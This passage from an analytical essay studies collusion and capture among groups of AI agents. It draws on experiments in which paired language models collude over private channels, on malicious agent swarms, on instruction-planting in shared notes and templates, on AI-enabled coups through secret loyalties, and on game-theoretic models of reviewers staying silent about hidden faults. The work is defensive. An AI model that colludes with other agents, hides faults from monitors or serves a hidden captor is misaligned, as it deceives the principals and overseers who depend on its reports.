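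These results measure how readily agents accepted help in two games, one of which was about bluffing. An agent may be less willing to take an unfair advantage when doing so would harm a real employer.

### Colosseum

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are supposed to cooperate. Their main test imitates a software team dividing up work. Six agents each represent an engineer with private information about skills and free hours. They discuss the work on a shared channel, and then each claims one task or none.

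The joint task is to maximise a single score for the team. The score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed. It falls with their cost and with each clash, when two agents claim the same task. Leaving aside a penalty for overwork, the cost of a task to an agent is roughly

cost = hours of effort ÷ (average skill + a small constant).

In one run, a one-hour review needed skills in interface design and security. It cost 1.12 for an agent good at both and 1.75 for one good only at security. The second agent therefore suggested that the first take it, which is the cooperation the designers want.

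The experimenters then pick two agents at random and give them a private channel, which they describe in the same neutral terms as the public one. In the "unprompted" version they change nothing else. In the "prompted" version they also tell the pair to maximise its own combined reward, which gives it a second objective. If *F* is the team's score and *G* the hidden objective, a member of the pair behaves as if it were maximising

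(1 − λ)*F* + λ*G*,

where λ runs from 0 for a loyal agent to 1 for one that cares only about the hidden objective. No agent calculates λ. The number describes how strongly the pair's instructions and messages pull it away from the team's task.

Nakamura and colleagues measure the result by regret, the reward that someone missed. The team's regret is the score it would have reached in normal operation minus the score it did reach. They formally define collusion as a loss of at least some chosen size, caused by a coalition's choices. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. For example, if a coalition of two missed an average of 2 points each and the other four agents missed an average of 5, the coalition's advantage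 would be 3. Separately, an AI judge reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

Using both measures distinguishes agents that plan to collude from agents whose choices favour the pair. Nakamura and colleagues sorted six models by how a private channel changed their behaviour.

| Pattern | Messages look more collusive | Choices favour the pair more | Models |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
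| Direct collusion | Yes | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| Attempted collusion | Yes | No | Kimi-K2-Instruct, Kimi-K2-Thinking |
| Hidden collusion | No | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini |

The Kimi models show the clearest collusion in their messages. In one run, a Kimi-K2-Instruct agent told its partner that it would claim a task publicly to push a colleague off it. But Kimi pairs gained little even when they moved first, and they passed over choices that would have served them better. A Kimi-K2-Instruct pair also gained less advantage when told to deceive the others than when told only to maximise its own reward.

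A larger test ran 19 models with and without the private channel, using ten matched pairs of runs per model. On average, the channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) is compatible with no effect. Larger models tended to show less unprompted collusion in their choices. Nakamura and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times in each condition and found that the channel increased the advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its high first result.

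The labels in the table are therefore better read as names for patterns than as settled facts about the six models. "Hidden collusion" is especially doubtful, since an extra channel may simply make it easier for two agents to avoid each other's tasks. The judge is also biased, because its scale gives high marks for secrecy and a private channel always involves some. It agreed with human readers about as well as one human reader agreed with the others, but a smaller judge model found less collusion in the same conversations. The judge's scores roughly follow the secret-agreement definition, while regret measures harm, so their disagreement isn't surprising.

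Each agent in the software test chose only once, with no earlier or later tasks. Suspicious private talk can therefore begin even in a group formed for a single task. For the same reason, the test could not show whether agents would learn to trust each other or to punish a partner that broke a promise.

### Networks and positions

Colosseum also varied which agents could talk to each other. In a complete network, every agent has a link to every other, and in a star, all messages pass through one hub. Unprompted collusion was less common in the complete network. The table shows the coalition's average regret in three networks, first in ordinary runs and then when a member posed as the group's organiser. Lower regret means the coalition did better.

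| Model | Star | Complete | Random links |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.6, then 3.2 | 4.7, then 3.6 | 4.3, then 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2, then 3.1 | 4.3, then 6.4 | 3.6, then 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 7.1, then 7.5 | 4.9, then 2.2 | 2.2, then 1.4 |

In ordinary runs, all three coalitions did worst in the star network. Posing as the organiser helped both GPT models there and hurt them in the random network, while the opposite was true for Kimi. Individual runs varied widely (from 0 to 20.2 for GPT-4o-mini in the star network), so these averages are too noisy to rank the networks by safety.

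A separate test with GPT-4.1-mini gives a clearer reason the network matters. Hostile agents in a meeting-scheduling task falsely claimed that colleagues were unavailable. Few agents believed this in complete and star networks, where every agent was within two links of every other and could check a claim with its neighbours.

An agent's powers can matter more than its links to other agents. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably achieved their hidden objectives, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. Some of the successful coalitions benefited without lowering the hospital's overall score. Nakamura and colleagues' formal definition would not count these cases as collusion unless the auditor had included the hidden harm in the score, for instance by penalising leaks of private data.

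### Groups with and without a leader

Ren and colleagues compared centralised and decentralised groups of malicious agents. They simulated a social network with 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones, mostly using the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the centralised groups, a leader reviewed the group's progress and told active members what to do, such as promoting a neglected post. In the decentralised groups, agents recognised their partners' posts and decided for themselves whether to support them. A second simulation replaced the social network with an online shop where dishonest buyers helped dishonest sellers.

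Decentralised groups did more harm than groups with a leader in both settings. Their false posts drew more likes, reposts and approving comments from ordinary users, and their sellers sold more and made more profit. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the different tactics that agents tried without a leader, whereas a leader's followers came to behave alike. Repeating the misinformation test with Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent results. After the platform put warnings on their posts, the agents wrote many more new posts in more careful language.

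The malicious agents in the decentralised group could read a shared record of the group's progress and their partners' notes on what had worked, so their collusion was not quite tacit. When Ren and colleagues removed the partners' notes, the group did less harm. The decentralised group's advantage may have come from combining free choice with shared lessons. It may also depend on how good the centralised group's leader is, since a small model that sends every agent after the same post is a weak test of central control.

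The agents also had no choice about joining the group. Their instructions assigned them to a malicious group with the aim of spreading misinformation, and included the number of partners they had and what determined which posts users saw. The simulation is therefore evidence of what such groups can do once someone has set them to work, but not of how often agents would form one unprompted. Its results also may not apply to other kinds of work. Many small, varied actions add up on a social network, but agents trying to slip a fault into a billing program might need a precise plan.

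### A working definition

From here on, collusion means cooperation between agents that works against their principal or against a rule set for them. The cooperation can be explicit or tacit, and secrecy is evidence of collusion but not a requirement. A monitor that keeps quiet to protect another agent is colluding, and so are agents that openly share answers after their examiner has told them to work alone. Planning a surprise party is not collusion, even though it is secret, and neither is a monitor's report to the company that runs it.

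Price fixing is harder to classify. Sales agents that keep prices high may serve their principals well, so this counts as collusion only if a rule forbids it. If the rule bans agreements and the agents merely react to each other's prices, someone has to decide whether the rule covers them. The agents in Ren and colleagues' simulation were also loyal to whoever instructed them, but they colluded against the platform's rules. If an attacker had permanently turned another company's agents to the same purpose, that would have been capture as well as collusion.

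Some cases are hard to classify. Agents that plan to cheat but don't, like the Kimi pairs, have attempted collusion. Such attempts deserve a separate count because a transcript can't show whether the agents would act on the plan next time. If a principal gave no instruction about a shared file, an auditor has to guess whether using it went against the principal's interests. The hardest case to judge from outside may be two copies of one model that both approve the same faulty code. They colluded if each expected the other to return the favour, but if their shared training left both unable to see the fault, they only made the same mistake.

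## What counts as capture, and by whom

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. A state can force people to pay taxes and follow rules. A firm profits if the state uses that power to pay it a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Firms with a lot at stake offer politicians money, jobs and campaign help, while each voter has too little at stake to follow the details. Stigler did not use the term "regulatory capture", but discussions of the subject almost always cite him.

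Stigler's evidence for his theory was weak. In the 1930s, US states tended to set stricter limits on the size and weight of trucks where railway freight hauls were short. Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence, because trucks competed with trains more on short routes. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that hauls may be longer in sparsely populated areas, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Showing that a party benefited from a decision therefore doesn't establish that it influenced the decision.

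Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for more evidence than a list of who benefited. They define regulatory capture as a process that "consistently or repeatedly" directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that others could disprove, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused a good part of the move.

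### Capture of a group of agents

A group of AI agents is captured when a lasting change makes it serve a party other than its rightful principal. Suppose a team of billing agents reads a file of project notes before each job. A vendor gets an instruction into the file to approve the vendor's invoices without checking them, and the team does so from then on. The vendor has captured the team, at least for that part of its work. The change counts as lasting because it continues without further effort from the vendor until someone finds the instruction or a reset removes it. If the group was formed for a single task, that may take only an hour.

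A one-off compromise doesn't change how the team behaves afterwards. If a fraudster uses a forged email to get the team to pay one false invoice, but the team handles the next invoice correctly, the fraudster has deceived the team without capturing it. The same email would lead to capture if an agent saved the email's instructions as a standing rule.

Collusion requires agents to cooperate, but once is enough, as when a coder and a reviewer trade approvals on a single afternoon. Capture can happen without cooperation, since every member of the billing team may just be following the false note. The two overlap when agents work together to gain lasting control of a group.

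A legitimate change of instructions can look exactly like capture in a transcript. Suppose a new finance director tells the billing team to pay one vendor without the usual checks. Whether this is capture depends on whether the company's rules allow the director to give that order. An auditor therefore needs a record of who may give the group which instructions, as well as the group's messages.

Carpenter and Moss's tests apply to agents with two changes. First, a written mandate from the principal can replace the public interest. The auditor looks for a shift away from the mandate towards some party, and for actions by that party that caused the shift. A rise in a vendor's orders does not prove capture if the vendor simply became cheaper. Second, it is more practical to drop Carpenter and Moss's requirement to prove intent, which is harder to establish for an AI agent than for a railway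 company, and ask only whether the captor's actions caused the change. If no one's actions did, the group has drifted, even if someone benefits.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. A company can apply the same test to its agents. A team of billing agents that overpays one vendor by 2% may be worth keeping while engineers look for the cause, but the company should immediately stop a team that pays fake invoices.

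### Possible captors

A captor can be a single agent or a coalition. Reid and colleagues use "substrate capture" to mean that some agents gain disproportionate influence over the medium through which all of them interact, including its rewards, identity checks and working norms. For example, an agent that maintains the billing team's notes could shape what every other agent treats as normal procedure. Standing agents have more opportunity to do this because they build up resources, reputation and information. But a task-bound agent could do it too if its notes outlast it, and an informal practice can become entrenched once enough agents follow it. Agents can also gain control of the systems that vouch for them and of any power to punish them.

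An outsider has no place in the group but can alter what its members read, such as a web page, a supplier's document or a tool's description, and the altered text may contain instructions. Reid and colleagues warn that such instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent through ordinary messages, and that an affected agent may change their form before passing them on. They can also spread between agents that never communicate directly, through a shared tool registry or a reputation system.

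Outsiders may not need to give an agent any instructions to capture it. An article in ProMarket's series on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's paper objects that it usually matters a great deal whether regulators believe a rule will do good, so scholars should study what information regulators receive and why they find it credible. Similarly, a purchasing agent that reads only one vendor's account of product quality may favour that vendor while following its principal's instructions exactly.

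When several people have authority over the same agents, one of them can capture the agents. Suppose the head of sales tells the billing agents to give certain customers a discount and to leave it out of the reports that go to finance. Every instruction comes through a valid account, but the agents no longer serve the company as a whole. Current models are poorly suited to this situation. According to Reid and colleagues, developers typically train them for one user and one context, and the models do not reliably keep different principals' information apart. Agents also tend to treat a request from an agent above them as properly authorised. Stigler's reasoning about voters suggests that the manager with the most to gain will win, because that manager will take the trouble to write detailed instructions, while each of the others has too little at stake to read the transcripts.

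The supplier of a model can influence every group of agents that runs on it. It would be capture if the supplier secretly trained the model to put the supplier's interests above its customers'. Deleting the agents' notes would not remove that preference, because it would be in the model's weights, and any new team on the same model would share it. An ordinary update is not capture, even if it changes how the agents behave, so long as the customer has agreed to such updates.

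### AI-enabled coups

A state is the largest organisation that a human captor could take over. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group or even one person might use advanced AI to seize one. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. It considers the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup.

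Even dictators currently depend on other people. According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, military force requires personnel and governments need civil servants, so a leader who loses their cooperation may lose power. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation. The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then deploy, such as autonomous military robots. Senior officials might instead keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gather power until they could stage a coup.

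AI soldiers with a secret loyalty are a clear case of capture, because they appear to serve the state but serve someone else. Open loyalty to a leader is harder to judge. A president may lawfully command the army, so AI soldiers that obey his ordinary orders are doing their job. He has captured them if they would also obey orders the constitution does not let him give. Their ordinary behaviour may not show this, so someone would have to test their response to unlawful orders in advance.

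Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several parties. They advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to win over more than one supplier, which would restore some of the protection that comes from needing many people's consent.

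One reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from those of the people they work for) to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. The reader granted that a successful coup would be some evidence that the systems were obedient, since they would have handed power to the person who ordered it. But that evidence would arrive only after the plotters had taken the risk.

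*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to Anthropic's Mythos model. It predicts that comparable skill at cyberattack will spread to competitors and eventually to open models, so that a coordinated attack on important digital infrastructure would require fewer people and less expertise. A small group might then seize power through well-timed disruption, without overwhelming force. This is a good reason to expect easier attacks, but a weaker reason to expect successful coups, because the plotters would still need people or machines to govern the country afterwards, and skill at cyberattack does not provide them.

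### The price of a supervisor's silence

An agent that wants to act against its principal has to get past whoever checks its work. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studies this problem in human organisations with three levels, made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. Only the agent produces anything, and the supervisor's job is to find out what the principal cannot see. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports on it.

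If the principal can observe all payments between the engineer and the worker, this is easy to manage. The principal pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker according to the engineer's report. Hidden transfers make this harder, because a worker who gains from a good report can share the gain with an engineer who conceals the faults. In Tirole's extreme case, the principal has no other source of information about quality, so the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

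A simple calculation shows how large a reward for honesty would have to be. Suppose a coding agent gains 8 points if a fault in its work stays hidden. It can offer the reviewer a favour in return for silence, but some of the value is lost on the way. To give the reviewer a benefit worth *b*, the coder must spend (1 + *L*)*b*, where *L* is the rate of loss. The coder will spend at most 8, so the largest bribe the reviewer can receive is

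*b* = 8 ÷ (1 + *L*).

The principal must offer at least this much for a report of the fault. When *L* is 1, half of what the coder spends is lost and a reward of 4 is enough. When *L* is 0.25, the reward must be at least 6.4, and with no loss it must be at least 8.

Some of the loss comes from the need to hide the bribe. Money leaves evidence, so Tirole expects most hidden transfers to take other forms. Workers may avoid making trouble for a foreman who protects them, and defence contractors may later hire the officials they dealt with. An AI agent might repay a lenient reviewer by quickly approving the reviewer's own code the following week.

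Lasting relations probably lower *L*, because repeated dealings can enforce a promise that no court would. Suppose the coder offers the reviewer a future favour that would reduce the coder's own payoff by 8 points. If the reviewer thinks it has only an even chance of receiving the favour, the offer is worth 4, as when *L* is 1. If the coder has kept its word before and the reviewer now puts the chance at four in five, the same offer is worth 6.4, as when *L* is 0.25. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) similarly traces regulatory capture to repeated dealings between a regulator and an interest group. Tirole concluded that organisations may want to keep some relations short. Companies move managers between jobs and hire outside consultants, and academic journals use anonymous referees, who deal with an author only once.

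However, the principal also learns more about a supervisor over time. Tirole doubted that this would make up for the supervisor's closer ties with the worker. The worker knows the truth and can immediately tell whether the supervisor concealed it, while the principal may need a very long record to judge the supervisor's loyalty. The balance could be different for AI agents, since a company can save all their messages and have another model repeat the reviewer's check on the same code.

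Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) show that large rewards for reporting faults, meant to stop supervisors taking bribes, also tempt them into extortion. A reviewer that earns points for every fault it reports could threaten an honest coder with a false report. In their model, the best design may tolerate bribery but never extortion, because extortion punishes good behaviour. They recommend making information "hard", meaning that others can verify it. A reviewer could do this by attaching a failing test to each report.

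The principal can also reduce what the coder stands to gain. Laffont and Tirole (1991) find in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that organisations respond to the threat of capture by lowering the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. If a hidden fault were worth only 2 points to the coder and *L* were 1, a reward of 1 would be enough. A software company could lower the stakes by limiting how much code a single approval can release.

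All these results depend on supervisors and agents that respond to rewards. Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (2025) applies the same three levels to AI and assumes that AI supervisors are self-interested and need incentives to monitor carefully. Its results are mathematical and do not test whether language models behave this way. A deployed language model earns no wage, so its "reward" can only be a goal in its instructions or a tendency from its training. The points in the example therefore do not show how large a reward a real reviewer would need. Tirole's theory is more useful for identifying which agents can do each other favours and are likely to meet again.

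### How many seats a captor needs

A captor needs to control only enough members of a group to determine its decisions. The table compares four ways for seven agents to decide whether to accept changes to a program. In each case, the captor wants either to force through a harmful change or to block all changes.

| Arrangement | Seats needed to force a change through | Seats needed to block all changes |
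| :- | :- | :- |
| Hub: an orchestrator decides, with six advisers | 1 (the orchestrator) | 1 (the orchestrator) |
| Hierarchy: a head, two managers and four workers | 1 (the head), or 2 (both managers) if the head relies on their reports | The same |
| Flat group with a majority vote | 4 | 4 |
| Flat group with a unanimous vote | 7 | 1 |

The hub and the hierarchy are the easiest to capture if the captor can choose its target. A captor that can reach only one agent, chosen at random, has a one-in-seven chance of reaching the orchestrator. The powers attached to an agent's position also matter, as control of the shared supplies did in Nakamura and colleagues' simulated hospital. Where members vote, a captor might also add members of its own under false identities.

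Suppose that a captor has a 0.1 chance of winning over each of the seven agents, independently of the others. It then has a 10% chance of controlling the hub. To control a majority vote it must win at least four reviewers, and the chance of that is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.3%. The number 35 is the number of ways to choose four reviewers out of seven, and the other terms cover five, six and seven. A unanimous vote would make a forced change almost impossible, at one in ten million. But the captor would have a 52% chance of winning at least one reviewer, which could then block everything.

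The advantage of a majority of reviewers over a single reviewer depends on their being captured independently. If a single cause captures either all seven reviewers or none, the chance of a captured majority is 10%, the same as for one reviewer alone. Even a small common cause removes much of the advantage. Suppose each reviewer still has a 10% chance of capture, but 2 of those percentage points come from a cause that captures all seven at once. The chance of a captured majority is then about 2.1%, nearly eight times as high as with full independence.

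AI reviewers are likely to share several causes of failure. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses, so an input that misleads one may mislead all of them. They also described a conformity bias that leads agents to reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. So a captor that wins over one persuasive reviewer might win over others during the discussion. The company could have the reviewers vote before they talk and run them on different models. But different models may offer little protection if the reviewers all read the same false notes. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's naming game, models from three companies usually made the same choice when given the same history.

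Discussion can also protect a group, as it did in Nakamura and colleagues' meeting-scheduling task, where agents could check a false claim with their neighbours. It may help the reviewers expose a captured colleague if they can test the disputed code, but it may spread the capture if they can only exchange opinions.

### How long a capture lasts

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss caution that this was one potentially interested observer's prediction, not proof that the railways captured the commission. Still, a standing group could be at greater risk than a task-bound one even if it did not become easier to capture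 with age.

Suppose that each task carries a 1% chance of capture and that no one notices when it happens. If the company resets the group completely after every task, the group serves a captor in 1% of tasks. If the company never resets it, the chance that a captor controls it by task *n* is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% by task 100.

| Reset | Chance that a captor controls the group at task 100 | Average number of tasks under a captor, out of 100 |
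| :- | :- | :- |
| After every task | 1% | 1 |
| After every ten tasks | 10% | 5 |
| Never | 63% | 37 |

Resets reduce the amount of work that a captor controls after each success, but not the chance that a captor succeeds at least once. Over 100 tasks, that chance is 63% on all three schedules. A company can get some of the benefit of resets through detection. If it usually found and removed a capture after ten tasks, a standing group would spend about 9% of its tasks under a captor in the long run.

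The constant 1% is assumed for convenience. A standing group might learn to recognise a trick that would be new to a fresh group, but a patient attacker can learn a standing group's habits. The calculation also assumes that a reset removes everything the captor changed. If the members are replaced but their notes are kept, the false line may remain.

Every new group of agents starts from a template that sets its role descriptions, tools and model, and an orchestrator often assigns its first tasks. Whoever controls the template or the orchestrator captures each new group as it forms. Resetting a group then restores the captor's control, because the replacement agents come from the same source.

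Suppose that, as well as the 1% risk within each task, there is a 0.1% chance per task that someone corrupts the template, and that no one repairs it. Even with a reset after every task, the chance that a captor controls the group at task 100 is now

1 − 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%,

and the average number of tasks under a captor rises from 1 to about 6. If fifty teams use the same template, the captor gains all fifty at once. A standing group formed before someone corrupted the template would be safe from this, as long as it did not reload its instructions.

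A company that relies on task-bound groups therefore needs to protect the template more carefully than any one team. It could keep an earlier copy for comparison and require several people to approve changes. If the company finds that someone has captured an orchestrator, it also has to find the agents the orchestrator created. Reid and colleagues warn that these can keep running, unseen and unsupervised, after the orchestrator has stopped.

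## Does dissolving a group prevent collusion?

Dissolving a group limits how long a captor can control it. It might also prevent collusion, because agents that will never meet again can't repay each other's favours. This argument for task-bound groups comes from the theory of repeated games, which also shows several ways agents could keep colluding after their group dissolves.

### The argument from repeated games

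Suppose the coder on the billing team has hidden a fault, and the reviewer has skipped some of its checks. Each knows what the other did and can report it to the company or stay silent. The argument that dissolving the group would end their silence has four steps:

1. Silence has a cost, since an agent that stays silent gives up the reward for reporting its partner.
2. An agent accepts that cost only because it expects its partner to return the favour later, or to punish a betrayal.
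3. Dissolving the group after the task removes both prospects.
4. Each agent therefore does better to report. Each can also predict that the other will report, so neither relies on the other's silence.

Suppose two agents each get 6 points if both stay silent. If only one reports the other, it gets 10 and its partner gets nothing. If both report, each gets 2. In a single task, reporting is better whatever the partner does, because an agent that reports gets 10 instead of 6 if its partner stays silent, and 2 instead of nothing if its partner reports.

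Now let *p* be the chance, after each task, that the same two agents get another one together. Suppose both stay silent until the other reports, and report every time after that. An agent that always stays silent can expect

6 + 6*p* + 6*p*² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − *p*),

while an agent that betrays its partner at once can expect 10 now and 2 in every later task, or

10 + 2*p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Silence is at least as good as betrayal when *p* is 0.5 or more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for two sellers who keep prices high. The threshold is the gain from betrayal divided by the difference between the payoffs from betraying a partner and from competing with it. With the payoffs here, that is (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.5.

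This threshold is low, because with a 0.5 chance of another task the two agents work together only twice on average. They could also interact that many times within one task. A coder and a reviewer who handle thirty code changes during one repair have many chances to return a favour before anyone dissolves the group.

In theory, two agents would not collude if both knew when their group would end. If both know that the thirtieth review is the last, neither has a reason to stay silent in it. Silence in the twenty-ninth then can't be rewarded in the thirtieth, so neither has a reason to stay silent there either, and the same argument applies to every earlier review. But this works only if each agent is sure that the other will reason this way through all thirty steps, so a company should not rely on it.

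The argument also assumes that somebody rewards reports. If reporting a silent partner earned 5 points instead of 10, an agent whose partner stayed silent would do best to stay silent too, even in their last task together, so dissolving the group would make no difference.

A company can also weaken collusion without dissolving anything, by making betrayal hard to detect. Keppo and colleagues extend their model to cases where a seller notices a rival's betrayal only some of the time. If the partner learns of a report with probability ρ, the agents in the billing example need

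*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + ρ).

The threshold rises from 0.5 when the partner always finds out to 0.67 when it finds out half the time, and to 0.91 when it finds out one time in ten. Confidential reporting could therefore have some of the same effect as dissolving a group, even in a group that lasts for years.

### Twenty agents with changing partners

A company might keep changing which agents work together instead of deleting them. Suppose it has 20 agents and pairs them at random in each round. After each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so on average 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 more rounds follow. Betraying a silent partner still gains 4 points.

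If only the victim remembers the betrayal, the betrayer suffers only when the two meet again. The victim is one of 19 possible partners, and each meeting with it costs the betrayer 4 points (2 instead of 6). The expected loss is

9 × 4 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.9,

so betrayal pays. If every agent can read about the betrayal, every later partner will punish it, and the expected loss is 9 × 4 = 36.

| Arrangement | Expected loss after a betrayal that gains 4 | Chance of another round needed for silence |
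| :- | :- | :- |
| The same two agents every time | 36 | 0.5 |
| 20 agents, only the victim remembers | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 20 agents, everyone can read of it | 36 | 0.5 |

When everyone reads a shared record, 20 near-strangers are in the same position as a permanent pair. Without a shared record, the size of the pool matters. If only victims remember, a pool of *n* agents can keep silent only if the chance of continuing is at least (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. When that chance is 0.9, a pool of up to ten agents could still keep silent, so a company that rotates partners among a handful of agents may gain little.

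The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation if each carries a label showing new partners whether that person has broken the rules. The community then enforces the norm, although most of its members never saw the offence.

Kandori also showed that cooperation can sometimes survive without labels, through contagion. An agent that has been betrayed stops trusting anyone and betrays its next partner, who then does the same to another. In the pool of 20, the number of distrustful agents would roughly double each round at first, and almost every agent would be distrustful after about six rounds. An agent that started the betrayals and kept going would collect about 47 points in total, against 60 for staying silent. Private memory could therefore be enough to protect collusion even in a large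 pool.

Contagion is also fragile, because one mistaken report would trigger it. A company could exploit this by adding an agent that always reports what it sees. If agents can see who reported whom, this agent would do less damage to the collusion, because the others could punish it and continue to trust each other.

All these arrangements depend on information persisting from one round to the next. Contagion and the victim's revenge need private memory. A public record needs a store that several agents can read. It also needs fixed names, because a betrayer that can return under a new name escapes punishment. If the company deletes all of this after every round, agents have the same incentives as in a single task, and reporting is again the better choice.

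### Drexler's case

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued since 2019 that builders can prevent even very capable AI systems from colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates the conditions that make this possible.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Number of agents | Few | Many |
| If one agent refuses to join | The others can carry on | The whole scheme fails |
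| Histories and objectives | Similar | Diverse, or directly opposed |
| Communication | Free between any two agents | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visibility |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Common to all | Not shared |

Dissolving a group mainly affects the row on decisions. Drexler expects good engineering to produce most of the right-hand column anyway. For example, a developer who wants stable results will run the same fixed model on one problem after another, which amounts to "history-blind, single-move decisions". A developer who wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose answers and others check them for mistakes.

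The number of agents helps only in combination with the row below it. Suppose each agent independently has a 5% chance of reporting a scheme, and one report is enough to stop it. The chance that at least one agent reports it is 19% with four agents and 64% with twenty. But if three agents can carry out the scheme, adding more mainly gives them more possible partners. The protection would also be weaker than calculated here if the agents run on the same model, as with the seven reviewers.

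Drexler builds these conditions into his open agency model, an alternative to one powerful agent that makes and carries out its own plans. In an open agency, some systems generate competing plans, others criticise them, and people choose a plan with the critics' help. Agents with limited tasks then carry it out within a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the results. For the billing repair, a company could have two models each propose a fix, a third look for faults in both, and an engineer pick one.

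The plan specifies roles but not which systems fill them. Drexler says that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. A company could follow the plan and still have a single model propose, criticise and audit the same work. It would have separate roles but lose the diversity that is supposed to make collusion difficult.

### Cooperation without a past

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, replied that this would not work on systems much more intelligent than people. If twenty such systems would all gain by cooperating, he thinks it is arrogant to expect clever incentives to make them betray one another. In his view, they would not need a shared history, because each could model the kinds of system it might face and cooperate if it judged them likely enough to do the same. People would be left out because they could not model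 the AI systems well enough to join.

The billing example shows what this would take. Let *r* be the probability, in an agent's own estimate, that its partner will make the same choice that it does. If the agent stays silent, it expects 6*r*. If it reports, it expects 2*r* + 10(1 − *r*). Silence is better when

*r* ≥ 10 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.71.

This calculation does not depend on any earlier or later task. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Some argue that an agent's choice cannot change its partner's, so reporting always earns more. Others point out that two copies of a program given the same input will act identically, so an agent that meets its copy can only earn 6 or 2.

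Drexler claims that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so describing a group that would collude does not refute him. He also rejects the picture of twenty minds with lasting goals, since a system can perform a task better than any person without having goals beyond it. He would treat several copies of one model as a single source of advice. He would also restrict their communication channels, deny them a common clock so that they could not time their actions together, and rerun them from saved states to see how they behave when circumstances change.

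Yudkowsky accepted that builders might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he doubted that such systems could do enough to protect the world before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler thought they could, for instance by designing and testing defences.

Drexler's logic is sound, but the existence of some safe arrangement doesn't mean that a particular company's arrangement is safe. His case also assumes that builders can keep agents from having a history and can make them different in ways that matter. The coding agents of 2026 often have notes, mailboxes and shared files, which give them access to much more of their history than the question-answering systems he had in mind.

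The cooperation Yudkowsky describes requires only accurate knowledge of what kind of system the partner is, not memory of past dealings or a way to recognise individuals. If he is right, dissolving a group would make no difference, but mixing different systems might still help by making partners harder to predict.

### Can fresh agents coordinate?

Current models can sometimes match each other's choices without having interacted before. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, the model had to choose the same answer as an unseen partner, without messages or memory. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

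Aharon and colleagues' score divides the chance that two answers match by the chance of a match under random choice. A score of 1 is no better than random, and a perfect score on a question with five options is 5. On the Amsterdam questions, people averaged 1.85, a group of three large Llama models 2.24 and a pair of large Qwen models 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models averaged 2.50 and people 2.18, although the paper says people did better there. Aharon and colleagues also report that models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less.

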